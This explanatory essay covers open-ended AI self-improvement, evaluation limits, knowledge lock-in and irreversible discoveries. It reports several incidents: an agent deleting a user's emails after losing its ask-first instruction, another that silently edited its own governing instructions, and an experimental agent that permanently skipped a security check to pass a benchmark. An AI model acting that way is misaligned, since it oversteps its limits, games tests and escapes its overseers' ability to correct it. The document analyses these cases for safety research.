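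Ordinary testing relies on later outputs resembling earlier ones. If 0.3 per cent of a system's outputs were harmful, a random sample of 1,000 would contain no harmful outputs only about 5 per cent of the time. A clean sample is good evidence that the rate is lower, as long as the system keeps producing the same kinds of output. An open-ended system, by definition, eventually produces outputs that are harder to predict from what the observer knew at the time of the test, so the sample provides little evidence about them.

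This shows only that a judgement can become outdated. Harmlessness could stay as predictable as the colour of the blue-painted artifacts if something reliably enforced it, such as a sealed environment with no way to affect the outside world. Sheth and colleagues say their version of the argument for alignment doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone.

The formula also leaves out the most worrying case, in which the observer rates the later artifact as safe and is wrong. Both risks in the formula are estimates that the observer makes at time t, so it covers only cases where the observer already expects the later artifact to be too dangerous. A developer in that position could at least stop.

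Sheth and colleagues give early examples from OpenClaw, a personal AI agent. One agent had been instructed to ask before acting, but it lost that instruction when the software shortened its working memory, and it began deleting its user's emails. Another reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its own behaviour, and people noticed only two weeks later. These are incident reports rather than experiments, and neither system was fully open-ended. Any test of the second agent before it scheduled that job would not have covered the instructions the job added.

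### What can anchor a loop

None of this shows that self-improvement must end in self-deception. Outside tests, tasks that the system has never seen and human review can all correct its judgement. Chen and colleagues rank sources of judgement by how reliable they are, and find that the systems with the strongest results tend to use the most reliable ones:

| Source of judgement | Example | Main weakness |
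|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | A program that checks a proof | Cannot tell whether the theorem matters |
| Running the result | Software tests | Bad code can pass an incomplete test |
| A model's opinion | An AI reviewer | Limited by that model's competence, and systems can learn to please it |
| The system's own confidence | A high probability for its own answer | Favours confident mistakes |

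A little outside evidence may help a lot. In one experiment that the survey describes, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55 per cent, and the models mostly rephrased what they had already written. A single outside check in the third round restarted their progress.

An autonomous system has also detected that its own evaluator was misleading. Over several weeks, the system managed the later stages of training for a 30-billion-parameter model without human involvement. Its internal score kept reaching new records while its results on an external measure stayed the same. The system then began to treat a high internal score as a warning sign about a candidate. It finished eighth of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard. This is encouraging, but it is one case, and the system could detect the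 problem only because it had an external result for comparison.

Outside tests also become less informative the more often a search consults their held-out tasks. If 1,000 candidates each have a 50 per cent chance of solving any given task, and all of them attempt the same 50 tasks, the best will score around 72 per cent by luck alone. A system that picks the winner will seem to have improved a great deal, and only testing it on new tasks will show that it hasn't.

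A self-improving system may keep a flaw it learned from a bad benchmark even after it switches to a good one. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment with Hyperagents, which can edit their own procedure for making improvements. Researchers contaminated the benchmark with tasks that the agents could solve by skipping a standard check of a website's identity. The system added a permanent instruction to skip that check. Its descendants inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further evolution on a clean benchmark. Evolution on a clean benchmark probably does little to remove a flaw that the benchmark doesn't measure.

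### When the standard ought to change

Keeping the standard fixed also has a drawback. A loop can be honest, varied and stable and still optimise something that is no longer worth optimising, which Chen and colleagues call frame lock-in. If the battery company had scored materials only on how well they conduct, its program might have gone on perfecting sulfides that no customer could use. Adding stability in moist air to the score would have changed the standard for the better.

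Cao and Yang call the difficulty of recognising such improvements the verifier gap. Part of the gap is only delay, as in a drug trial that may take years even though everyone knows in advance what would count as success. The harder part is new concepts whose value the current evaluator cannot measure at all. For example, "entropy" and "gene" became valuable through theories and experiments that nobody could have described before the concepts existed.

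One proposal is to keep a new concept if it shortens the descriptions of a family of tasks by more than the length of its own definition, and if it makes some previously unsolvable task solvable with the available computing. A concept that takes 200 bits to define and saves 30 bits per task meets the first condition only if it applies to at least seven tasks. An evaluator given only five relevant tasks would reject it, even if people will eventually find thousands. The formula is clear enough, but nobody can list all the tasks in advance.

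Moral standards sometimes need to change too, as they did when people turned against slavery, so anyone who wants AI systems to help with moral questions has a reason to let the systems' standards develop. But a system that gradually stopped caring about people could also describe that change as progress, and the description would be correct by its new standards.

For batteries, there is a reasonable way to tell the difference. Pu and colleagues recommend running the old and revised improvement procedures from the same starting point, with equal budgets, and judging both by the same outside tests. Cao and Yang add that a system should correct its provisional standards whenever real outcomes arrive. For example, a battery that fails in a customer's car is evidence against any standard that rated it highly.

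Moral standards have no test whose result everyone accepts, as they would accept that a battery had failed. People have relied instead on argument and on the ability of people harmed by a standard to object to it. A system that revises its values alone has no such critics unless someone provides them, and current models are poor substitutes. Chen and colleagues cite a test in which twelve leading models assessed the soundness of 1,099 research proposals and were consistently too optimistic compared with earlier ratings by human reviewers.

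## Can human knowledge narrow along with the systems?

People can correct a self-improving system only if their judgement is at least partly independent of it. Including people seems to help. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites a story-revision experiment in which AI-only groups lost diversity, while mixed groups of people and AI balanced creativity and diversity better. But people also learn from AI systems. If a reviewer's opinions came from the system under review, their approval is weak evidence that the system is right.

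### Counting the same evidence twice

A chemist might tell a chatbot that sulfides are the most promising electrolytes. If the developer trains the next version on conversations like this one, the new version may recommend sulfides to the chemist, who takes the advice as a second opinion even though it is partly based on the chemist's own.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, turned this loop into a mathematical model. One AI and N − 1 people all want to know the same quantity, such as how well a material conducts:

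1. *Measurement.* In each round, everyone, including the AI, measures the quantity with a random error of variance σ². After t rounds, the average of one's own measurements has a precision of t/σ². Precision is one divided by the variance, so it expresses confidence.
2. *Exchange.* The AI reads every person's overall belief, and every person reads the AI's. People don't talk to each other.
3. *Discounting.* The AI multiplies the precision of each person's belief by λ₁, its trust in people. People multiply the precision of the AI's belief by λ₂. Trust of 1 means taking the stated precision at face value, and trust of 0.1 means counting a tenth of it.
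4. *Combination.* Everyone averages these beliefs with their own measurements, giving more weight to whatever has more precision, and adds up the precisions.

This would be the correct way to combine independent evidence. But the AI's belief already contains what each person believed earlier, so people count their own evidence again, and the AI then learns from the result. If p is the precision of one's own measurements and q the precision of an overall belief, then

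q_AI(t + 1) = p(t + 1) + (N − 1)λ₁ q_person(t)

q_person(t + 1) = p(t + 1) + λ₂ q_AI(t)

The AI's confidence therefore returns to it two rounds later, multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. Qiu and colleagues prove that if this factor is 1 or less, everyone's belief converges on the truth. If it is greater than 1, the group settles on a false value and becomes ever more confident in it.

With 100 people, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough for lock-in. If both trust levels are 0.11, the number is 1.21. A measurement then eventually counts 1.21 times as much as one made a round trip later, and about 14,000 times as much as one made 50 round trips later, so new evidence can no longer change anyone's mind. If both are 0.09, the number is 0.81 and the echoes die away. The group is still overconfident, but later measurements count enough to correct early errors.

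However, "false" only means not exactly right. In the example with trust of 0.11, the group's final error would typically be about 3 per cent of the error in a single measurement, because the errors in 100 people's early measurements mostly cancel out. The result is much more worrying if people start with the same mistake, which averaging can't remove, or if the question is a moral one that nobody can measure.

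The condition also depends on the AI treating each additional person as additional evidence. If it averaged people's confidence instead, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), and the group would go wrong only if λ₂ were above 1, meaning people trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues note that people do tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. They also list forces the model leaves out, such as fact-checking and abilities that AI systems acquire without learning from people.

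Training a model to recognise repeated evidence might weaken the loop. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes a simulation in which people relayed an AI's reports back to it without adding anything new. Models trained to discount these relayed reports had average errors 65 to 91 per cent lower, depending on the model and the measure. Discounting would be harder in real conversations, because people rarely say where an opinion came from.

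### What the chat logs show

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They extracted the concepts people mentioned and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts on small branches and general groups near the root. Their main measure of diversity was

D = 1 − ln E[T/T(u, v)] / ln T

Here u and v are two concepts drawn at random from people's messages, T is the number of concepts in the tree, and T(u, v) is the number on the smallest branch that contains both u and v. D is 0 if every concept drawn is the same and 1 if every pair is unrelated. If the tree has a million concepts and the smallest branch containing each pair has 1,000, D is 0.5.

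The main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion. The trend in diversity turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a new GPT version, and each change was statistically significant. Over the whole year, though, diversity fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. Qiu and colleagues then followed the most active users individually. All six versions of that analysis linked updates to lower diversity, but only two results were significant.

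This is moderate evidence that diversity changed around the updates, and weaker evidence that the updates caused the change. It does not show that training on people's messages was responsible, since a new version also differs in abilities and style, and people may have started using it for other tasks. People's messages to a chatbot are also a poor guide to whether they would change their minds. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. They suggest a randomised experiment, for example with a browser extension that alters the chatbot's answers for some people.

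They also ran a simulation in which 100 AI agents discussed political questions with an AI "authority" that summarised the agents' views. On all four questions, the agents converged near one extreme. The same small model played both the agents and the authority, and no new evidence arrived, so the result may reflect the model's tendency to converge, as in the picture loops, more than how people would behave.

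Competing models might not lead everyone to the same views. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) simulates 5,000 people choosing among four similar models by political fit, while each model adapts to its own audience. When the people and models were responsive enough, small initial differences between the models grew into lasting ones. Such differences would preserve a range of views across society, although each audience might hear fewer of them.

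### When popularity makes a method better

Knowledge can also narrow when no one misreads the evidence. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) examined technologies with increasing returns, which become more useful as more people adopt them. A research method can have increasing returns too, because when many laboratories use it, students learn it, programmers write software for it, and journals can easily find reviewers.

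Suppose half of all laboratories prefer method A by 2 points and the other half prefer method B by 2 points. Each time a laboratory adopts a method, that method's value rises by 0.1 points for everyone. Laboratories choose one at a time in random order, so at first each choice is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one adoption. Once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, even the laboratories that prefer B get more value from A, and everyone chooses A from then on. One of the methods gets this far ahead after 441 adoptions on average, and each is equally likely to win.

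The winner can also be the worse method. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, gives payoffs from a second version of Arthur's model, in which all adopters have the same preferences:

| Earlier adoptions of the method | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of method A | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Value of method B | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first laboratory chooses A because it gives 10 points and B gives 4. That makes A even more attractive, so every later laboratory chooses it too. The first 100 laboratories get 1,495 points in total, but they would have got 1,885 if they had all chosen B.

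The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that people can often foresee such losses and prevent them. A company that owned method B could sell it below cost at first and recover the money later. This argument is weaker for science, where most methods have no owner and nobody knows the payoffs of a method that hardly anyone has tried. A public funder could still pay for early trials of several methods.

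Research topics may behave differently from methods, because scientists get credit for being first and a crowded topic becomes less attractive to the next person. In Arthur's model, diminishing returns like these keep both options in use. Rivalry between research groups can also preserve alternatives. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026) recounts how mathematical physicists in Cambridge dismissed the circulation theory of lift, which explains how wings keep aircraft up. Their rivals in Göttingen developed the theory, and the British eventually accepted it.

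Mabrok nevertheless argues that science as a whole is at a local optimum. To reach better theories, researchers would have to give up familiar mathematics, training and funding. AI could make that switch harder by making current methods more productive. In the table, if A has 90 adopters and AI adds 5 points to A alone, the next laboratory that considers B faces a gap of 20 points instead of 15.

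Mabrok argues from historical cases and does not measure how good the missing theories would be. Mabrok also suggests that AI might help, because its training data include abandoned methods and it has no career invested in the popular ones. Claude's 3SUM algorithm, which reused decades-old work, is a good example.

### Has science become narrower?

The largest study is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (*Nature*, 2026). Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to find papers that apply AI among 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They represented each paper as a point in a space where similar papers lie close together. The distance from the centre of a sample to its furthest paper was 4.63 per cent smaller for AI papers than for others. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 per cent less likely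 to cite each other, which suggests that more groups were working in parallel on popular problems.

Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who did not, so they had good reason to continue even if the field as a whole became narrower. Hao and colleagues' best explanation for the narrowing was that AI work clusters where data are plentiful. But they could not fully establish cause and effect, and most of the AI in their sample was older than today's language models. AI papers made up 0.75 per cent of the total, so they could be much narrower than the rest without noticeably narrowing science as a whole.

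AI-generated ideas seem to be narrower as well. Tang and Yang (2026) generated 219,655 research ideas for *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, using five language models and five ways of organising the models. For each idea, they supplied five related papers and asked for something new. Within a research area, the ideas were 7.5 per cent less spread out than human papers, though not in mathematics. They also stayed closer to their starting papers than later human work did. Combining ideas from different models closed only about a third of the gap in spread, so competition between AI companies may add less variety than one would hope. Four of the models were small, and all are well behind the best models of late 2026.

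Scientists who write with AI may also move towards familiar subjects. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, studied grants from two American agencies, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health. They ranked each award by how much it differed from the agency's recent grants. Awards with heavy signs of AI writing ranked 4 to 5 percentile points lower on this measure than those with few, even when the same scientist had written both. Rewriting older abstracts with AI barely changed their scores, so a shared writing style probably doesn't explain the result. But the study can't rule out that scientists used AI more for their conventional projects.

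Studies of the whole literature are more reassuring. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. Topic diversity stayed flat in physics and mathematics. It fell in computer science, but the fall began years before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since 2021. Biomedical papers seemed to converge sharply after 2022, but most of that convergence disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases about matters such as licensing and authors' roles.

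Individual scientists have been moving into new fields more often. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine. In 2025, 35.5 per cent of them published in a field that was new to them, up from 30.4 per cent in 2022. Papers also became more evenly spread across topics, so these moves don't seem to have narrowed science by concentrating it in a few fields. The study can't show that AI caused these changes, and the scientists whose writing most resembled AI's were already more exploratory than others before 2023.

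The clearest case of AI widening research is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In 2021 its developers released hundreds of thousands of predictions almost all at once. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) compared proteins whose structures were already known with proteins whose structures were not. Basic research on the second group rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to the first, though early drug development had not risen. This fits the explanation that AI work goes where data are plentiful, because AlphaFold supplied data where they had been missing.

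Together, these studies suggest that much AI-assisted work is narrower than other work but has not yet narrowed science as a whole. That could change as AI-assisted work makes up a larger share of research. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) reports that AI-related publications in the natural sciences rose by more than a quarter between 2024 and 2025, to about 80,000.

### Could people undo it?

Economists and Qiu and colleagues use "lock-in" for entrenched methods or beliefs, but such entrenchment need not fix humanity's long-run future. In the table above, a determined funder could reverse the narrowing, though it would be expensive. Once A had 90 adopters, a small subsidy for B would achieve nothing. But if the funder made up the difference for the next 51 laboratories, at a total cost of about 383 points, B would become the better choice for every laboratory after them.

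Escaping lock-in can take a long time. Britain kept using small coal wagons until after the Second World War, although larger ones could have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent. Replacing them required thousands of separate decisions, and the rules on ownership made each one unprofitable for the railways. The change came quickly once the government nationalised the railways and the mines. Geometric algebra, a mathematical language for describing space, was obscure for nearly a century before the physicist David Hestenes revived it in the 1960s. He could start from the old papers because they had survived, but the subject is still marginal in physics teaching.

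Narrowing would be much closer to true lock-in if people could no longer recognise a better alternative or act on it. People in power might bring this about deliberately, but it could also happen gradually if everyone learned how to judge ideas from the same few AI systems. Old books would still contain the alternatives, but nobody would take them seriously. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) questions whether there is still a body of human behaviour that AI has not influenced, which researchers would need for comparison. It argues that how far behaviour narrows will depend partly on how many companies supply the models, how similar the models' answers are, and how closely people follow those answers.

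## When does a discovery become irreversible?

Whether people can undo a discovery depends partly on what they kept from before it. David Hestenes could revive geometric algebra because the old papers had survived, and the Darwin Gödel Machine can return to an earlier agent because its archive still holds the code. Biologists have gone furthest, by keeping a frozen record of evolution in a laboratory and running parts of it again.

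### Evolution with a freezer

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor. Every day his laboratory moves 1 per cent of each population into a fresh flask with a little glucose, and every 500 generations it freezes a sample. The frozen bacteria stay alive, so researchers can thaw a sample and let it evolve again from that point.

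The flasks also contain citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot feed on when oxygen is present. After more than 31,000 generations, one of the twelve populations gained this ability and grew several-fold. None of the other eleven had done so after 65,000 generations, according to the review *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018). The ability might have come from a single, extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time, or earlier mutations might have made the final step possible, so that the outcome depended on this population's history.

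Reruns can distinguish the two. If one rare mutation was enough, early samples should produce citrate users about as often as late ones. Zachary Blount restarted the population from 16 points in its history and replayed it thousands of times, and only bacteria from generation 20,000 or later evolved the ability again. He found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells or among 9 trillion cells grown from samples of the first 15,000 generations (Blount, 2011, *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*).

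*Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) examined why the ability to feed on citrate took so long to appear. Feeding on citrate would have helped the ancestor slightly, but other mutations helped it much more, and bacteria with those mutations outcompeted the rest. The adaptations to glucose then made citrate use harmful for a time. It became useful again only after further mutations, when competition had eased enough for a weak citrate user to survive and improve.

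The result depends on the conditions in Lenski's flasks, and history matters less when someone selects for a particular outcome. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, point out that no other population has gained the ability to use citrate in the 20 years since, which makes the change look like a historical accident. But in an earlier study with Van Hofwegen, they had isolated new citrate users through prolonged and intense selection for that ability.

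It also matters less for some traits than for others. After 2,000 generations on glucose, the twelve populations differed greatly in how well they grew on maltose, another sugar. After researchers moved them to maltose, most of these differences disappeared within 1,000 generations.

Frozen samples also let the laboratory undo a mistake. In January 2003 the citrate population's flask turned cloudy, and the laboratory threw the population away because it suspected contamination. In March it restarted the population from a sample frozen at generation 33,000. The flask turned cloudy again within three weeks, and this time the researchers tested the bacteria and found they were living on citrate.

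Even extinction has been reversible. Bacteria that could not use citrate lived alongside the citrate users for more than 10,000 generations, then died out between generations 43,500 and 44,000. In *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015) tested their suspicion that the citrate users had evolved to outcompete them. The lost type survived in all 20 reruns from generation 43,500 and all 20 from generation 40,000. When the researchers added a few thousand cells per millilitre of the lost type to flasks from after the extinction, its numbers rose about a thousandfold in a week. They concluded that a rare laboratory accident had probably killed it. If each rerun from generation 43,500 had had a 14 per cent chance of extinction, there would have been only about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in 20 reruns.

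Ecoffet and colleagues propose similar tests for open-ended search in software. Researchers would run a search, copy it, continue the copies with different random numbers and measure how far apart they end up. Restoring such a search is even easier than thawing bacteria, but it restores only the program. If the battery company's system has emailed a recipe to a customer, loading yesterday's copy will not unsend the email.

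### How small risks add up

Suppose each step of a search has a chance h of causing an event that nobody can undo. The chance that no such event happens in n steps is (1 − h)ⁿ. If h is 0.001, the chance of at least one such event is 63 per cent within 1,000 steps and 99.995 per cent within 10,000.

Physicists use this model for radioactive decay, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies it to AI agents' failures on long tasks. If h is 0.001, the half-life is 693 steps. An operator who wanted an 80 per cent chance of avoiding the event could run the search for only 223 steps, or only 10 steps for a 99 per cent chance. If self-improvement makes the system ten times as fast without making each step safer, it accumulates as much risk in one year as it previously would have in ten.

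The total risk can stay below 100 per cent for ever only if h keeps falling quickly enough. Eubanks (2008) shows in *Survival Strategies* that the yearly risks must add up to a finite number. If h starts at 0.001 and falls by about 1 per cent with every step, running the search for ever carries a total risk of about 9.5 per cent, the same as running it for 100 steps at the original rate.

If h is 0.001 divided by the step number, it falls too slowly to prevent the event, which is certain to happen eventually. But the total risk after a trillion steps is still only about 3 per cent, and it doesn't reach 50 per cent until roughly step 10³⁰¹. So a proof that disaster is certain in the long run may be of no practical interest, because what matters is the risk that accumulates over the period someone cares about.

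Eubanks describes two ways to reduce the risk, being many or being smart. As an example of the first, someone who stores data on a hard drive with a 50 per cent chance of failing each year could add one independent drive a year and rebuild any that fail. The data would then have a 29 per cent chance of lasting for ever. But any constant risk of losing every copy at once, such as a fire in the building that houses them, would reduce that chance to zero.

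A species can survive most disasters because its many members live in different places, and some of them escape. Similarly, Lenski could lose a population of bacteria and continue his experiment, because he had twelve flasks and kept frozen samples. A civilisation confined to one planet has no such backup, so it has to predict dangers that it has never experienced.

### Two endings

Some irreversible events are good. A search might find a defence that permanently rules out a certain kind of attack, though people who wanted to keep the option of using that attack would not call this good. Suppose there is an agreed standard for good and bad endings, and each step has a chance b of ending the search badly and a chance g of ending it well. Let B be the chance that the search eventually ends badly. It ends badly at the current step with chance b, or continues with chance 1 − b − g and then has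 the same chance B of ending badly. So B = b + (1 − b − g)B, which gives B = b/(b + g).

| Policy | Bad ending, per step | Good ending, per step | Share of runs that end badly | Average length in original steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.001 | 0.002 | 33% | 333 |
| Half speed | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 33% | 667 |
| Screen out 90% of bad steps | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 5% | 476 |
| Same screening, but it also blocks half of the good steps | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 9% | 909 |

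Slowing the search delays the ending but doesn't change how likely each ending is. Screening makes a bad ending less likely, even if it blocks half of the good steps, as long as it blocks a larger share of the bad ones. A screen that blocked 90 per cent of both would still leave a third of runs ending badly.

The delay still has some value because people live through the extra time. It would be more valuable if they used that time to build a better screen.

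### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can draw balls but can't put them back. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than care.

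Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing terrible crimes, and countries cannot reliably solve problems that require global cooperation. People also have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

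He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability:

- *Easy destruction (Type 1).* Nuclear bombs require kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, a tiny minority of people could have destroyed hundreds of cities.
- *Incentives to attack (Type 2a).* During the Cold War, neither superpower could expect to find all of the other's missile submarines. If tracking them had been easy, each side might have attacked first out of fear that the other would.
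- *Many small harms (Type 2b).* If the climate had been several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, ordinary driving and farming might have warmed the world by 15 or 20 degrees.
- *Hidden danger (Type 0).* A physics experiment might set off a reaction that destroys the planet, although everyone involved had good reason to think it was safe.

Type 0 would be the hardest to screen for, because the people screening may share the mistake. Before the first nuclear test, scientists on the Manhattan Project calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and they were right. In 1954, American scientists calculated that a new bomb would release between 4 and 8 megatons. It released 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the reaction.

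Bostrom counts an event as "devastation" if it kills at least 15 per cent of the world's population or cuts global output by more than half for over a decade. Humanity might recover from either, so a black ball in this sense need not lock anything in.

A commenter in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, a forum discussion, objects that the urn makes disaster look inevitable if people keep drawing, though Bostrom himself doesn't claim this. The objection is fair, because disaster is certain only if the chance of a black ball doesn't fall fast enough, and earlier inventions can reduce that chance or make a later black ball less harmful. Bostrom himself adjusts the picture by suggesting that the balls have textures, which give people some idea of a ball's colour before they draw it, and that elastic bands join some of the balls, so that drawing one pulls others along.

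### Why curiosity leads into traps

The urn analogy leaves out how the person drawing decides when to stop. Most reinforcement learning research avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved what happens to certain agents when this assumption fails.

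The theorem makes two assumptions. The first, a demanding one, is that in any world a computer could simulate, including worlds with chance in them, the agent's choices eventually become as good as the best possible choices from its situation at that point. The second, which the paper calls "No Heaven", is that nothing the agent can do in the real world brings it close to the maximum reward forever. Under these assumptions, any event will, with probability 1, either happen or permanently move out of the agent's reach. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or, as the paper puts it, incapacitated.

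The proof is easiest to follow with a lever that the agent has many chances to pull:

1. Suppose the agent pulls the lever five times and then never again.
2. There is a possible world that has looked exactly the same so far, but in which the sixth pull brings the maximum reward for ever.
3. In that world the agent would miss this reward for ever, which would violate the standard. The agent can't tell which world it is in, so it has to keep pulling the lever, without limit, though perhaps less and less often.
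4. If every pull has at least a chance ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n pulls is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows.

Step 3 needs the No Heaven assumption, because an agent that already gets almost the maximum reward would lose nothing by ignoring the lever. In the hazard model, the agent may explore less over time, but its exploration can't fall fast enough to keep its total risk finite.

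No practical system meets this standard, and the theorem gives no time by which anything must happen. The standard is also oddly lenient in that an agent in a trap counts as behaving optimally, since nothing it could do from there would be better.

The second outcome in the theorem might even be desirable for a search that could release a dangerous organism. If somebody permanently removes the system's access to the organism, the system can no longer release it. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out safe exploration, but such an agent will not become safe just by becoming more cautious.

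The alternative is to give up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent with two buttons. Button A always gives a reward of 0.5. Button B gives nothing until some unknown step and then gives 1 for ever, but the agent initially assigns a 50 per cent probability to B never giving a reward. The agent discounts future rewards by 10 per cent a step. At first, trying B is worth 0.59 on average, compared with 0.5 for A. But if B fails at step 100, the agent assigns a probability of almost 1 to B never giving a reward, and another try is worth at most 0.46. The agent never presses B again, even if B would have started giving rewards at step 101.

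An agent like this can avoid traps, but sometimes gets stuck as a result. An agent with no map of its world cannot be sure of avoiding both. Cohen and colleagues propose letting a trusted mentor do the exploring, but how well this works depends on how well the mentor knows where the traps are.

### Four reasons people can't undo a discovery

The hazard model treats irreversible events as if they were all alike, but they differ in what it would take to reverse them:

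| Cause | Example | What undoing it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Physical destruction | The last members of a species die | A surviving copy |
| Knowledge that spreads | Anyone can read a simple recipe for a weapon | Everyone forgets it and nobody rediscovers it |
| Self-replication | A released species spreads across a continent | Removing copies faster than they multiply |
| Lasting control | One state uses a new weapon to stop all rivals | The controller's consent or defeat |

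Physical destruction is permanent only if no copy exists. If one of Lenski's bacterial populations is lost, it can be restarted from samples in his freezer. There was no such copy of the Neanderthals, and Bostrom thinks our species' better technology probably helped cause their extinction. Copying data and seed collections in advance is often cheap, but nobody knows how to copy a living society.

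Knowledge is harder to contain the more people have it. If each of 100 people has a 1 per cent chance of revealing a secret in a given year, the secret has only a 37 per cent chance of lasting the year. Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, tried to stop other physicists from publishing on it. They had little reason to listen unless he explained the danger, but explaining it spread the idea further. Secrecy can also fail without a leak. Spies helped the Soviet Union build its first bomb, but Bostrom notes that it would have succeeded without them within another year or two.

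However, the effects of a discovery don't always last, even if the knowledge does. When Bostrom wrote, only nine states had nuclear weapons, largely because the materials are hard to make. The same knowledge would have been far more dangerous if anyone could have used it to build a weapon at home.

If a discovery can replicate itself, people may have only a short time to reverse its release. Suppose someone accidentally releases a single organism whose numbers double every day, and a team can remove 1,000 a day. If the team arrives after nine days, it finds 512 organisms and clears them within two days. If it arrives after ten days, it finds 1,024, and from then on they multiply faster than it can remove them. Doubling the team gains only one more day. Real populations eventually run short of food or space, but by then they may have spread over much of a continent, as cane toads did in parts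 of Australia. Mirror bacteria, hypothetical cells built from mirror-image molecules, would raise the same problem if natural predators and immune systems could not control them.

Under lasting control, someone actively prevents the reversal. The other three causes leave people free to look for a remedy, but a ruler with a decisive weapon could punish anyone who tried. Lasting control is also the cause most directly linked to lock-in, because a person who can stop all opposition can decide which later changes to allow.

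A discovery can be irreversible for more than one reason. A self-replicating program would spread from computer to computer, and once people had studied it, they would know how to write another.

### Do discoveries bring their own remedies?

An optimist could reply that most dangerous discoveries lead to defences against them, and there is good evidence for this. The first nuclear weapons gave each superpower a reason to attack first, but by the mid-1960s both had used the same kind of research to build forces that could survive an attack and strike back. Many strategists credit these forces with making the Cold War more stable.

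A remedy for a dangerous invention may come too late. Suppose the invention has a constant chance of leading to disaster, which would take 100 years on average, and researchers have a constant chance of finding a remedy, which would take ten. The chance that disaster comes first is 1/11, or about 9 per cent, so the remedy usually comes in time. But with ten independent inventions of this kind, the chance that disaster comes first at least once is about 61 per cent.

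Faster research would help in this model, because the chance of disaster depends on how people behave, not on how fast the search runs. If the remedy took five years instead of ten, the risk from ten inventions would fall to 39 per cent. This is a serious argument for speeding up research on defences, but a weaker one for speeding up everything, because dangerous inventions would then also arrive sooner. Faster research would not help with Bostrom's Type 0, where the disaster happens before anyone knows that a remedy is needed.

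The historical record is also less reassuring than it looks. Humans have made many discoveries without destroying themselves, but nobody would be here to consult the record if they had. Some groups did encounter something like a black ball. Bostrom gives the example of the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Tasmania, for whom the European inventions that enabled ocean travel and conquest were devastating. The same inventions made Europeans richer, so whether a discovery brought its own remedy may depend on which group is considered.

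### The risks of stopping

Bostrom rejects ending all invention as a general policy for avoiding dangerous discoveries. It would be nearly impossible, and he thinks success would itself be an existential catastrophe, which he calls permanent stagnation. Someone content with present technology may disagree that stagnation would be a catastrophe, but a world that stopped inventing would still face asteroids, pandemics and wars fought with existing weapons.

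The two-endings model can include such dangers. Suppose one step at full speed takes one unit of time, and each unit carries a 0.0001 chance of a disaster unrelated to the search. Without screening, about 35 per cent of runs at full speed end badly. At a tenth of that speed, half do, because an outside disaster has more time to happen before the search reaches a good ending. If the search stops for ever, a disaster will eventually happen.

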